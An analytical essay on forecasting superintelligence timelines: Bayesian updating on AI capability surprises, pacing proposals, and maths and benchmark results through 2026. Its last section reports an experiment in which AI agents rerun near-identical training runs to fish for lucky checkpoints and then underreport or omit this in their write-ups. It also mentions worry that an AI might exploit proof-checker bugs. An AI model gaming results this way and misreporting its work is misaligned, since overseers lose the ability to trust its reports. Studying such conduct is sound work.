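Governments could delay superintelligence by a decade if they agreed to, but the steps companies have announced so far would hardly change the date. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower improvement in AI capabilities, both at Anthropic, which he runs, and at its rivals. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines possible legislation but still describes a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

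One of Dario Amodei's proposals is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version, and it has delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much each step would achieve.

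| Step | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks for Superhuman AI Researcher, 4 weeks for Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months for Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5–5 months for Top-Expert-Dominating AI |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because Anthropic's staff can spend the six weeks finding better methods and use them when training starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

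Waiting periods have more effect because they apply again to each new model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude once AI begins to improve itself, in which case 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks. Lifland estimates a shorter delay, presumably because the company can keep using its previous model during each wait. Häggström considers the commitment hopelessly inadequate, and compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

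The figures for the longer wait are high because Lifland assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, while Amodei would apply it only to significantly more capable models. Even with these figures, the wait would move few forecasts into the 2030s. If a forecaster gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving in 2029, spread evenly over the year, a five-month delay moves about 4 percentage points into the 2030s. A delay of two or three days moves less than a tenth of a point.

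*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes a deal between the United States and China that would bring a much longer delay. Axios' *First look* reports that under the plan, several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and share everything except their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders could check their work. The politics are against the plan, but Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still worth recommending the right policy to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

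Competition is the main reason to doubt a long slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier*, now signed by 1,386 employees, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone down together don't exist yet. American companies could slow down until they used up their lead over China, but Lifland says this would provide nowhere near the many years he thinks safety requires. A much longer delay would therefore need an international agreement. Someone who is confident that superintelligence would arrive by 2028 without such an agreement can't consistently think that arrival in the 2030s is much more likely than the agreement.

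## How should one surprise change a forecast?

A capability surprise is an AI result, good or bad, to which a forecaster had given a low probability. Under probability theory, the size of the revision to the forecast should depend on how much more likely the result was if superintelligence is near than if it is far off, not on how surprising the result feels.

### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will take over AI research before 2030. Call that the fast case, and everything else the slow case. A new model then passes a difficult test. The forecaster thinks this had a 60% chance of happening in the fast case and a 30% chance in the slow case, so the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. Bayes' rule, written in odds, is

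odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Before the surprise, the odds were 30 to 70, or 3 to 7. Doubling them gives 6 to 7, a probability of 6 ÷ 13, or 46%. If the model had failed, the odds would have been multiplied by 0.4 ÷ 0.7 = 0.57, and the forecast would have dropped to 20%.

That calculation doesn't use how surprising the pass was. The forecaster had given it a 39% chance overall (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3), so it wasn't very surprising. If the two chances of a pass had been 6% and 3%, it would have been very surprising, but the forecast would still have moved to 46%. If both had been 3%, the pass would have been about as surprising, but the forecast shouldn't have moved at all.

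We therefore learn little from a test that doesn't separate the two cases. In 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was so hard that failing it ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

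People usually update in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked how likely it was that the card came from each. Participants treated very weak evidence as if it were twice as strong, and reacted too little to strong evidence. They overreacted only when the likelihood ratio was below about 1.5. The paper's explanation is that people can't tell exactly how strong a piece of news is, so they respond moderately to all of it.

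Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) found in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* that people given the same information react too little when judging the underlying situation but too much when predicting the next outcome. If that carries over to AI, a good result might lead someone to raise their forecast of next year's benchmark scores too much, and their estimate of how likely it is that progress is fast too little.

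### Updates that should already have happened

Before the test, the forecaster expected to end up at 46% with a probability of 0.39 and at 20% with a probability of 0.61. The average is

0.39 × 46% + 0.61 × 20% ≈ 30%,

which is the original forecast. This always holds, and *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives the rule its name there. (Statisticians call it the law of iterated expectations.) If a pass would raise a forecast, a failure has to lower it, and the rarer outcome has to move it further.

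A forecaster at 30% might plan to move to 46% after a pass but stay at 30% after a failure, on the grounds that one failure means little. Weighted by the chance of each result, those two forecasts average 36%, so the forecaster should already be at 36%. A sceptic who lowers the forecast after every failure but dismisses every success makes the same mistake in the other direction.

The direction of a change can still be predictable. A forecaster might give superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving in each of 2027, 2028 and 2029, or 30% before 2030. There is a 90% chance that it doesn't arrive in 2027, in which case the forecast for arrival before 2030 falls to 20 ÷ 90, or about 22%. The forecaster can expect this drop but shouldn't lower the forecast early, because there is also a 10% chance that it rises to 100%.

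Carlsmith (2023) uses the same reasoning in *Predictable updating about AI risk* to argue that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their probability will one day be x times as high. Someone whose probability is 30% can give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 60%, and someone whose probability is 1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%.

Carlsmith's essay was aimed at people who expect AI to get much better but wait to see it before they react. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, which did not exist yet, will be "scary smart". This person would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if the model is scary smart and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate should already be 42%. Carlsmith worried that such people say something like 18%, because a distant model doesn't frighten them, and then leap to 50% when it arrives. Carlsmith admits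 to a similar mistake, having once published a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 alongside a 65% chance of sufficiently advanced AI. Dividing the first number by the second gives only an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI is built, and Carlsmith expected to be much more worried than that at that point.

Someone who is confident that time horizons will keep doubling every few months should already have accounted for that in their forecast for superintelligence. When a new model lands on the trend line, they learn only that the trend has lasted a little longer.

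Conservation also limits how much a forecast should swing back and forth. Augenblick and colleagues square each change in a probability and add up the squares. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, the total should on average equal the fall in uncertainty, measured as p × (1 − p). A forecast that starts at 30% has an uncertainty of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so its squared changes should add up to 0.21 on average by the time the answer is known. A move from 30% to 46% adds 0.026, so eight moves of that size, up or down, would nearly reach that total. A single forecaster could exceed it by chance. But Augenblick and colleagues found too much movement in stock option prices when the outcome was months away, and the outcome of a superintelligence forecast is usually further off than that.

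### Was the task easier than it looked?

According to Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, people once assumed that a computer would have to master thinking before it could play chess, because the only known chess players were people. But computers became very good at chess when they could do little else. Any AI success could likewise mean that the task needed less general ability than people had thought.

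This can be put into the calculation. Say the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the test has a shortcut, some way of passing without much general ability. With a shortcut, a model has a 70% chance of passing in the fast and slow cases alike. Without one, the chances are 60% and 30%, as before. The overall chances of a pass are then

- fast case: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 60% = 65%
- slow case: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%

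The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.3, so the pass raises the forecast to 36% instead of 46%. The pass also raises the probability that the test had a shortcut, from 50% to 64%.

Allowing for a shortcut also makes failure less informative, so a failure would now lower the forecast to 23% instead of 20%. Many people make the mistake of calling a test decisive while AI is failing it and easy once AI has passed, which means their forecasts can only go down.

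An explanation that somebody thinks of after a surprise may still be right, and sometimes the AI's answers can show whether it is. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* recommended reading the solutions and not just counting medals. In 2024 AlphaProof, a Google system that writes formal proofs, solved one of the hardest problems in the competition. Its proof ground through cases and resembled none of the seven solutions in the official guide, which is decent evidence of a shortcut.

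The explanation that a task was easier than it looked becomes less reassuring if people need it repeatedly. Someone who keeps finding that AI can do difficult tasks without general ability should wonder whether AI research also needs less general ability than they assumed. If so, AI could take over research sooner, even though each success was less impressive than it seemed.

### Level, rate and link

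A surprising result can raise the chance of early superintelligence by showing that AI is further along than expected, that it is improving faster than expected, or that the tested ability matters more for superintelligence than people thought. Forecasters who agree that a result was impressive may still forecast very different dates because they disagree about which of these it shows.

Suppose AI can do software tasks that take a person one working week, and this length doubles every seven months. A forecaster is estimating when AI will be able to do tasks that take a working year. Then a new model can do tasks twice as long as expected.

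| What the forecaster concludes | Doublings left | Months per doubling | Months to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the surprise | 5.6 | 7 | 40 |
| AI is one doubling further along | 4.6 | 7 | 33 |
| AI is one doubling further along and improving faster | 4.6 | 5 | 23 |
| The same, but the milestone needs tasks of ten working years | 8.0 | 5 | 40 |

Raising the estimated level of AI capability brings the forecast date forward by seven months, and also assuming faster progress brings it forward by 17 months in total. But if the model did well because this kind of task suits AI unusually well, a one-year horizon may mean less than the forecaster thought. Raising the required horizon from one year to ten cancels the whole gain. A single result is usually evidence mainly about the level, and it takes more than one data point to show a change in the rate of progress.

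Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) raised its probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%. That implies a likelihood ratio of a little over 2 for all the evidence together, which included several models that beat expectations and AI's work on some software projects that would have taken people months.

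The post changes its forecast only slightly when the first models beat expectations, since some models are bound to be above trend, and gives more weight to the next model doing it again. The author also expects more useful AI to speed up AI research, which would raise the rate of progress. The post is much more cautious about inferring progress in AI research from results on software tasks. AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas seemed to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while the author had expected about four times. But little of AI research is work like that, and the author thinks AI's judgement is improving considerably more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks.

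Nobody knows how strongly, in general, a jump in one ability predicts jumps in others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single underlying factor accounts for about half the variation in models' scores across many benchmarks, and suggests two possible reasons. In a "deep" world, all the scores depend on one ability, so a jump in mathematics is evidence about everything else. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because companies pay to improve each one, so a jump in mathematics is evidence about mathematics and about what companies are spending money on.

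The data fit both worlds fairly well. The "Claudiness" of the title is a second, much weaker factor. Anthropic's models have tended to be good at operating computers and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, which Epoch AI takes as slight evidence for the contingent world. A better test would be an unusual task that no company had trained for, but outsiders rarely know what was in the training data.

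### Counting the same evidence twice

Google released Gemini 3 with a table showing that it was the best model on 19 benchmarks. Suppose each result has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Multiplying the 19 ratios gives 32, which would raise a forecast from 30% to 93%. Counting the results as a single piece of evidence would raise it to 34%.

The true figure is probably much closer to the lower one, because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in exactly the same order. The median is still 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. These correlations are high partly because some of the comparisons span several years, and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one.

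Forecasters should judge each further result by how likely it was given the earlier ones. If, given the first record, a second had a 90% chance in the fast case and an 80% chance in the slow case, its likelihood ratio is only 1.125, which moves the forecast from 46% to 49%.

Many people don't make this correction. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants to estimate a number from four equally reliable signals. In one round the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Some participants saw the 12 on its own and then the average of 12 with each of the others: 10.5, 11 and 6. They had enough information to work out the original signals, but a large group averaged the four numbers they saw and got 9.88, which counts the 12 several times. When the experimenters showed people both versions, the great majority got it right, so the difficulty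 was in noticing the overlap rather than in the arithmetic.

Forecasts can overlap in the same way. If five forecasters shorten their timelines after reading the same METR report, their new dates add some evidence, because each forecaster has checked the reasoning, but less than five new reports would.

People also make the opposite mistake of dismissing odd results one at a time because none is enough by itself, which could make them miss a real change. Piccione and Rubinstein (2024), in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, point out that two weak signs of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. If an event has a 1% probability and two independent signs each have a likelihood ratio of 10, either sign alone raises the probability to only about 9%. Someone who averages the two will stay there, but together they raise it to about 50%.

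### Results that nobody announces

AI companies choose which results to publish. Suppose a company tries its model on ten tests and announces any success. Assume the tests are independent and the chance of success on each is still 60% in the fast case and 30% in the slow case. The company will then have at least one success 99.99% of the time in the fast case and 97% in the slow case. The likelihood ratio is 1.03, so the announcement should raise the forecast from 30% to 31%. The same success would have raised it to 46% if the test had been named in advance.

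Allowing for missing results is hard, even for careful forecasters. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) reports experiments in which some participants corrected for information they hadn't been shown, but many ignored it altogether. Before the Olympiad, Epoch AI noted that Google might publish AlphaProof's results only if they were good enough, but it wasn't sure how to adjust its probabilities for that.

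Failures can be selected as well. Critics look for questions that AI gets wrong, and Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them. The most informative results come from tests that an outside group chooses in advance and reports regardless of the outcome.

### Can anyone state these probabilities?

The obvious objection is that the 60% and 30% were made up. Nobody has watched AI take over research many times and counted how often a given test result came first. Carlsmith mentions that David Thorstad, a sceptic about AI risk, doubts whether anyone can yet estimate that risk soundly, and the same doubt applies to timelines. If the forecaster had said 50% instead of 30% for the slow case, the pass would have moved the forecast to only 34%. After the event, a forecaster can easily choose whichever number supports the conclusion they already wanted.

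Writing the numbers down first removes that freedom. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year, giving a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40. Within weeks, the result for Claude Opus 4.6 had made the low end of that range look implausible, and Cotra's guess had risen to more than 100 hours. Because the January numbers were on record, anyone could see roughly how surprising the result was.

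But a single forecast measures only how surprising a result is. Suppose two forecasters both start with a 30% chance of the fast case and a 20% chance of passing 40 hours. If the first gives passing 40 hours a 20% chance in both the fast and the slow case, then passing it should not change their timeline. If the second gives it 34% in the fast case and 14% in the slow case, then passing it should raise their probability of the fast case to 51%. To get a likelihood ratio, forecasters have to write down a prediction for each case.

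The Forecasting Research Institute tried something close to this in *Conditional Trees*, a study of AI extinction risk. Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much each answer would change their forecast. The questions about events before 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting websites, but the best question provided only about 6% of the information that knowing the answer to the extinction question itself would. The samples were tiny. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has since opened some of the questions to the public, with separate forecasts for each possible answer.

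The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a narrower case, in which people predicted the result of a trial on whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. After seeing the result, most of them slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large man-made outbreak. They also said they would double that estimate if a future trial showed a fivefold benefit.

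Recorded predictions can still be inaccurate. Over many questions, people can check whether the things they called 60% likely happened about 60% of the time. But if the fast case turns out to be true, they can't check their predictions for the slow case, and with superintelligence they may wait years to find out which case is true.

Even a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio limits how far a forecast should move. A forecaster who starts at 30% and can't decide whether a result has a ratio of 1.3 or 2 will end up between 36% and 46%. Going from 30% to 90% would take a ratio of 21, for example a result with a 63% chance in the fast case and only 3% in the slow one. Very few benchmarks produce results that are so much more likely in one case than in the other.

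## What have unexpected strengths shown?

Between July 2025 and November 2026, AI succeeded at four well-known challenges sooner than most people expected. Three were in mathematics, so their importance for superintelligence depends heavily on whether an AI that is good at mathematics will also be good at AI research.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best school-age mathematicians six problems that call for written proofs. In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, and Paul Christiano disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold by 2025. Christiano settled on 8% and Yudkowsky on at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that this counted for their forecasts.

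Christiano also wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. Both changes imply a likelihood ratio of about 2. He planned a smaller change if AI won gold in only some years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. In 2025 the models failed the sixth problem, so by his plan the result should have changed his probabilities by less.

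Much of the discussion under the bet was about how an AI could win without being generally good at mathematics. One commenter, a former Olympiad medallist, pointed out that a program can turn most geometry problems into algebra and solve them by lengthy calculation. A program using a collection of such tricks might have scored 35 out of 42 on the 2015 Olympiad paper, even with no hope of solving the sixth problem.

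The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad winners were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English, which was evidence against the idea that AI would need a special-purpose solver for each kind of problem. Success at the Olympiad also turned out to be a good guide to success in research mathematics. Ten months later, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the conjecture as the first somewhat famous problem to be settled this way.

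### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard, original mathematics problems, each with an answer that a program can check. In August 2025 Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, forecast that the best score would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected lower scores. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Todd blames part of the miss on his uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one, but AI stayed on the fast one. He had also underestimated gains at low scores. On a curve like FrontierMath's, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%. FrontierMath was therefore mainly evidence about the rate of progress, and it supported the fast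 trend.

It was weaker evidence about originality, because people already knew all the answers. Todd had suspected a large gap between solving problems like these and having new ideas, and he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize standard by December 2027. (The seven Millennium Prize Problems carry a reward of $1 million each.) Over 1,000 AI researchers answered a similar question in a December 2024 survey, and their median date was about 2054.

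OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September 2026, the same month that scores on FrontierMath reached 94%. A month later the company released more than 700 manuscripts on open problems. Guessing answers without being able to prove them can't explain success on problems whose answers nobody knew, although it might let a model pass FrontierMath.

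### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, so the test is aimed at learning something unfamiliar rather than recalling facts. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every game when the test launched in March 2026, while frontier models scored under 1%.

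In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's figures in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% on the standard setup.

ARC-AGI-3 has no forecast as well known as Christiano's, but progress on its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, suggests what people should have expected. OpenAI's best-known model in May 2025, o3, scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-6.2 Astra now scores 95.8%. Anyone who had watched this progress would have expected ARC-AGI-3 to last a year or two. It lasted eight months, which is short but not astonishingly so.

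The result counts against the view that language models can only rearrange what they have seen in training, because such a model should have stayed near zero. However, companies may have trained their models on similar games. The 30-point difference between Astra's two scores is also hard to interpret. The 100% score is the better measure of the model's ability if the standard setup hindered it, but 70.3% is better if OpenAI's engineers built some of the problem-solving into the adapted setup.

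ARC-AGI-3 is only loosely relevant to the argument that AI can't learn on the job. Players learn each game in one sitting, and the scores are too recent to show whether the same models also learn real jobs faster.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero. Those points determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given number. It was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and almost nobody expected a proof in 2026.

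Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that a month before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced, Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, had suggested 2050 as the date for one. The central estimate on Metaculus was 2035, and it had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that many Metaculus forecasters don't update often, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier. According to Williams, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, an average of roughly 2% for each of the five left.

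There was little sign of a proof in the summer. In August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported only that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem. Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof came from an internal model and also covers a more general statement.

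The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the code proves the right statement, then ran the proof through several independently written checkers. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proven unable to accept a false proof. Breitner, who wrote one of the two, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he started it after AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers and people began to worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics.

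According to Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz quotes, he was trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude towards the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then took dozens of steps that amazed him, and near the end it "far outpaced" him. His timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so the decisive work took about six weeks. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies for the month's results in general.

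People had long expected an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis to be capable of much more than mathematics. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in 2024 that he wouldn't want to meet such an AI, and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI converting the solar system into computing hardware to work on the problem. The actual proof needed a company's existing computers and a skilled mathematician. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) accepts that timelines are short but points out that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the real world, even though companies were training it for both.

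So the problem needed less general ability than people had assumed. It is too soon to know what will follow, but within a week the market price for someone resolving P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction but adds that 5% was too low.

### Does success in mathematics carry over to AI research?

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. For example, a researcher can run a new training algorithm and measure whether it is more efficient. Häggström adds that AI has advanced most in mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which have a lot in common with AI research.

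Yudkowsky also thinks the Riemann proof is better evidence than earlier successes. When OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, it was reasonable to suspect that AI was solving whichever famous problems suited it. That explanation is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it as a warning sign years in advance. It still partly applies, since AI could have solved any of several other famous problems and drawn similar attention.

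People often respond to the proof by saying that the problem must have been easier than everyone thought. Häggström quotes Nate Soares, who also warns about superintelligence, as replying that if so, radically more efficient AI algorithms may also be easier to find than everyone thinks. This is a good reply because 167 years of human failure turned out to be a poor guide to how hard the problem was for AI.

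The case against transfer rests on how cheaply and reliably a computer can check the work.

| Task | How someone checks an attempt | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | Expert graders read the proof | Very little |
| FrontierMath | A program compares the final answer | Whether the reasoning was sound |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The game shows whether the player has succeeded | Whether the player could learn something longer or messier |
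| Riemann hypothesis | Programs check every step | Whether anyone can understand the proof |
| New AI training method | Researchers train a model with it, usually a small one | Whether it works in a large model |

The last row differs from the others mainly in the cost of checking ideas. Suppose one in 1,000 of an AI's ideas works. If checking an idea costs $1, as it might in mathematics, finding a good one costs about $1,000. If each check is a training experiment that costs $100,000, finding a good one costs about $100 million. An AI with better judgement, whose ideas work one time in 50, would cut that to $5 million. An AI can make up for poor judgement in mathematics by trying a huge number of ideas, but it often can't afford to do so in AI research.

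The Riemann project shows how uneven AI's results can be. Every step that a computer could check was right. But Alpöge's attempt at a version for people to read ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The person, the AI and the mathematics were the same in both cases, so the main difference was whether a program could check the output.

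Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, makes similar complaints about OpenAI's October papers, which spread 372 results over 719 documents. She criticises them for failing to credit other people's ideas and for errors serious enough to justify retraction. Companies' hurry to publish is partly to blame, but explaining a result and relating it to earlier ones is a real part of research, and a program can't easily mark it.

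However, language models learned to write Olympiad proofs that satisfied human graders, even though a computer can't mark an English proof as mechanically as it can a number. Tao also links to a readable, heavily AI-assisted proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, so the mess around Riemann may be temporary. But experts agree much more on what counts as a correct argument in these fields than on which AI experiment to run next. In November, METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful.

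Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on a rival proof, called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026). Some of AI's skill in mathematics will very likely transfer to other work, unlike the chess skill of IBM's Deep Blue, because the Olympiad winners were language models, the same kind of system that companies use for coding and research. But Williams is right that AI might still struggle to plan a wedding even if it can solve the hardest problems in mathematics.

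The most plausible outcome is that AI research speeds up unevenly. Work that can be tested quickly and with little compute, such as making code run faster or searching for better algorithms in small models, should speed up soon. Choosing research directions and designing large experiments should take longer to speed up. Under the takeoff models described earlier, this could still bring superintelligence much closer, but how much closer would depend on how much a lab can learn from small experiments.

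### Which result should move the date most?

The Riemann proof should change the forecast most, though by much less than people might expect from the shock. It is the only one of the four surprises in which AI did something close to a full research project, finding ideas no person had and combining them over several weeks. The other three tested shorter tasks with solutions people already knew.

Suppose a forecaster gave AI a 30% chance of taking over AI research before 2030. They put the chance of a Riemann proof by the end of 2026 at 3% if that takeover was coming and 1.6% if it wasn't, which averages to the superforecasters' 2%. The proof was extremely surprising in both cases, but it should raise their 30% only to about 45%. A forecaster who had already shortened their timeline after Navier–Stokes and the October papers should move less, because those results made the proof more likely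 in both cases.

FrontierMath should change the forecast second most, because it showed early that the faster trend was real. A forecaster who noticed the 40% score at the end of 2025 had most of a year's warning. The Olympiad result justified a moderate change in 2025, but the research results have since superseded it. ARC-AGI-3 should change the forecast least for now. Models had also quickly reached high scores on its predecessor, so a high score was likely whether superintelligence was near or far off.

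## What have unexpected weaknesses shown?

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was a smaller advance than many people had expected, and some forecasters moved their dates later. By the following spring, progress in AI had made at least one of those changes look mistaken. Other weaknesses remain in late 2026, several of them in work that AI would have to do well to automate AI research.

### GPT-5 and a forecast that reversed

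At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought that a big increase in reinforcement learning might bring very fast progress, perhaps a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

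The first change implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.5 and the second about 0.8. His probability for the four years in between rose from 25% to 30%. The later figure fell less because steady progress had also made him more confident that AI wouldn't level off soon.

Greenblatt revised his forecast even though time horizons had been growing faster, doubling about every 135 days in 2025 compared with 185 in 2024. He suspected that much of the speedup was a single jump, and he expected doublings of around 170 days for the next two years. A commenter asked whether OpenAI had simply wanted a model that was cheap to run. If so, a modest result was likely whether progress was fast or slow, and it should have changed the forecast less.

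The best model's horizon reached about 40 hours by late November 2026. At 170 days per doubling, it would have reached about 16 hours, or 24 using METR's upward revision of GPT-5's figure. Starting from the revised figure, the horizon has doubled roughly every 134 days since GPT-5, almost exactly the pace Greenblatt had expected to slow. In April 2026, Redwood Research put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, higher than before GPT-5.

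The second part of his 2025 argument has held up better. He thought automation before 2029 would probably require AI to succeed at 80% of one-month tasks by the start of 2028, and he gave that a 25% chance. AI is now roughly on trend to do so. Doubling every 3.6 months from Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 would lead to one-month tasks around January 2028. But he expected it to take about two more years before AI could do all research engineering, and another 3 to 18 months before it could do all AI research. That would put full automation of AI research between spring 2030 and the middle of 2031.

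Greenblatt expected the gaps to be shorter if AI reached one-month tasks early. Still, Lifland and colleagues can be right about a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 only if the gaps nearly disappear. The gaps represent everything research requires that benchmarks don't measure, so the most relevant weaknesses are those that appear when AI attempts a whole research project.

### Attempts at whole research projects

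*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which agents had to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method people had recently published in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 hadn't seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

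On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI accounted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would make their method look better. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

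Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they only had to carry out a known idea. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, and Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original. So the models had trouble both coming up with a good idea and making one work.

This was only one method, which Epoch AI chose because it had worked. Most human teams would also fail to invent something as good with 3,000 GPU-hours, though nobody measured how many. Fable 5's score may also reflect Anthropic's deliberate limits on that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

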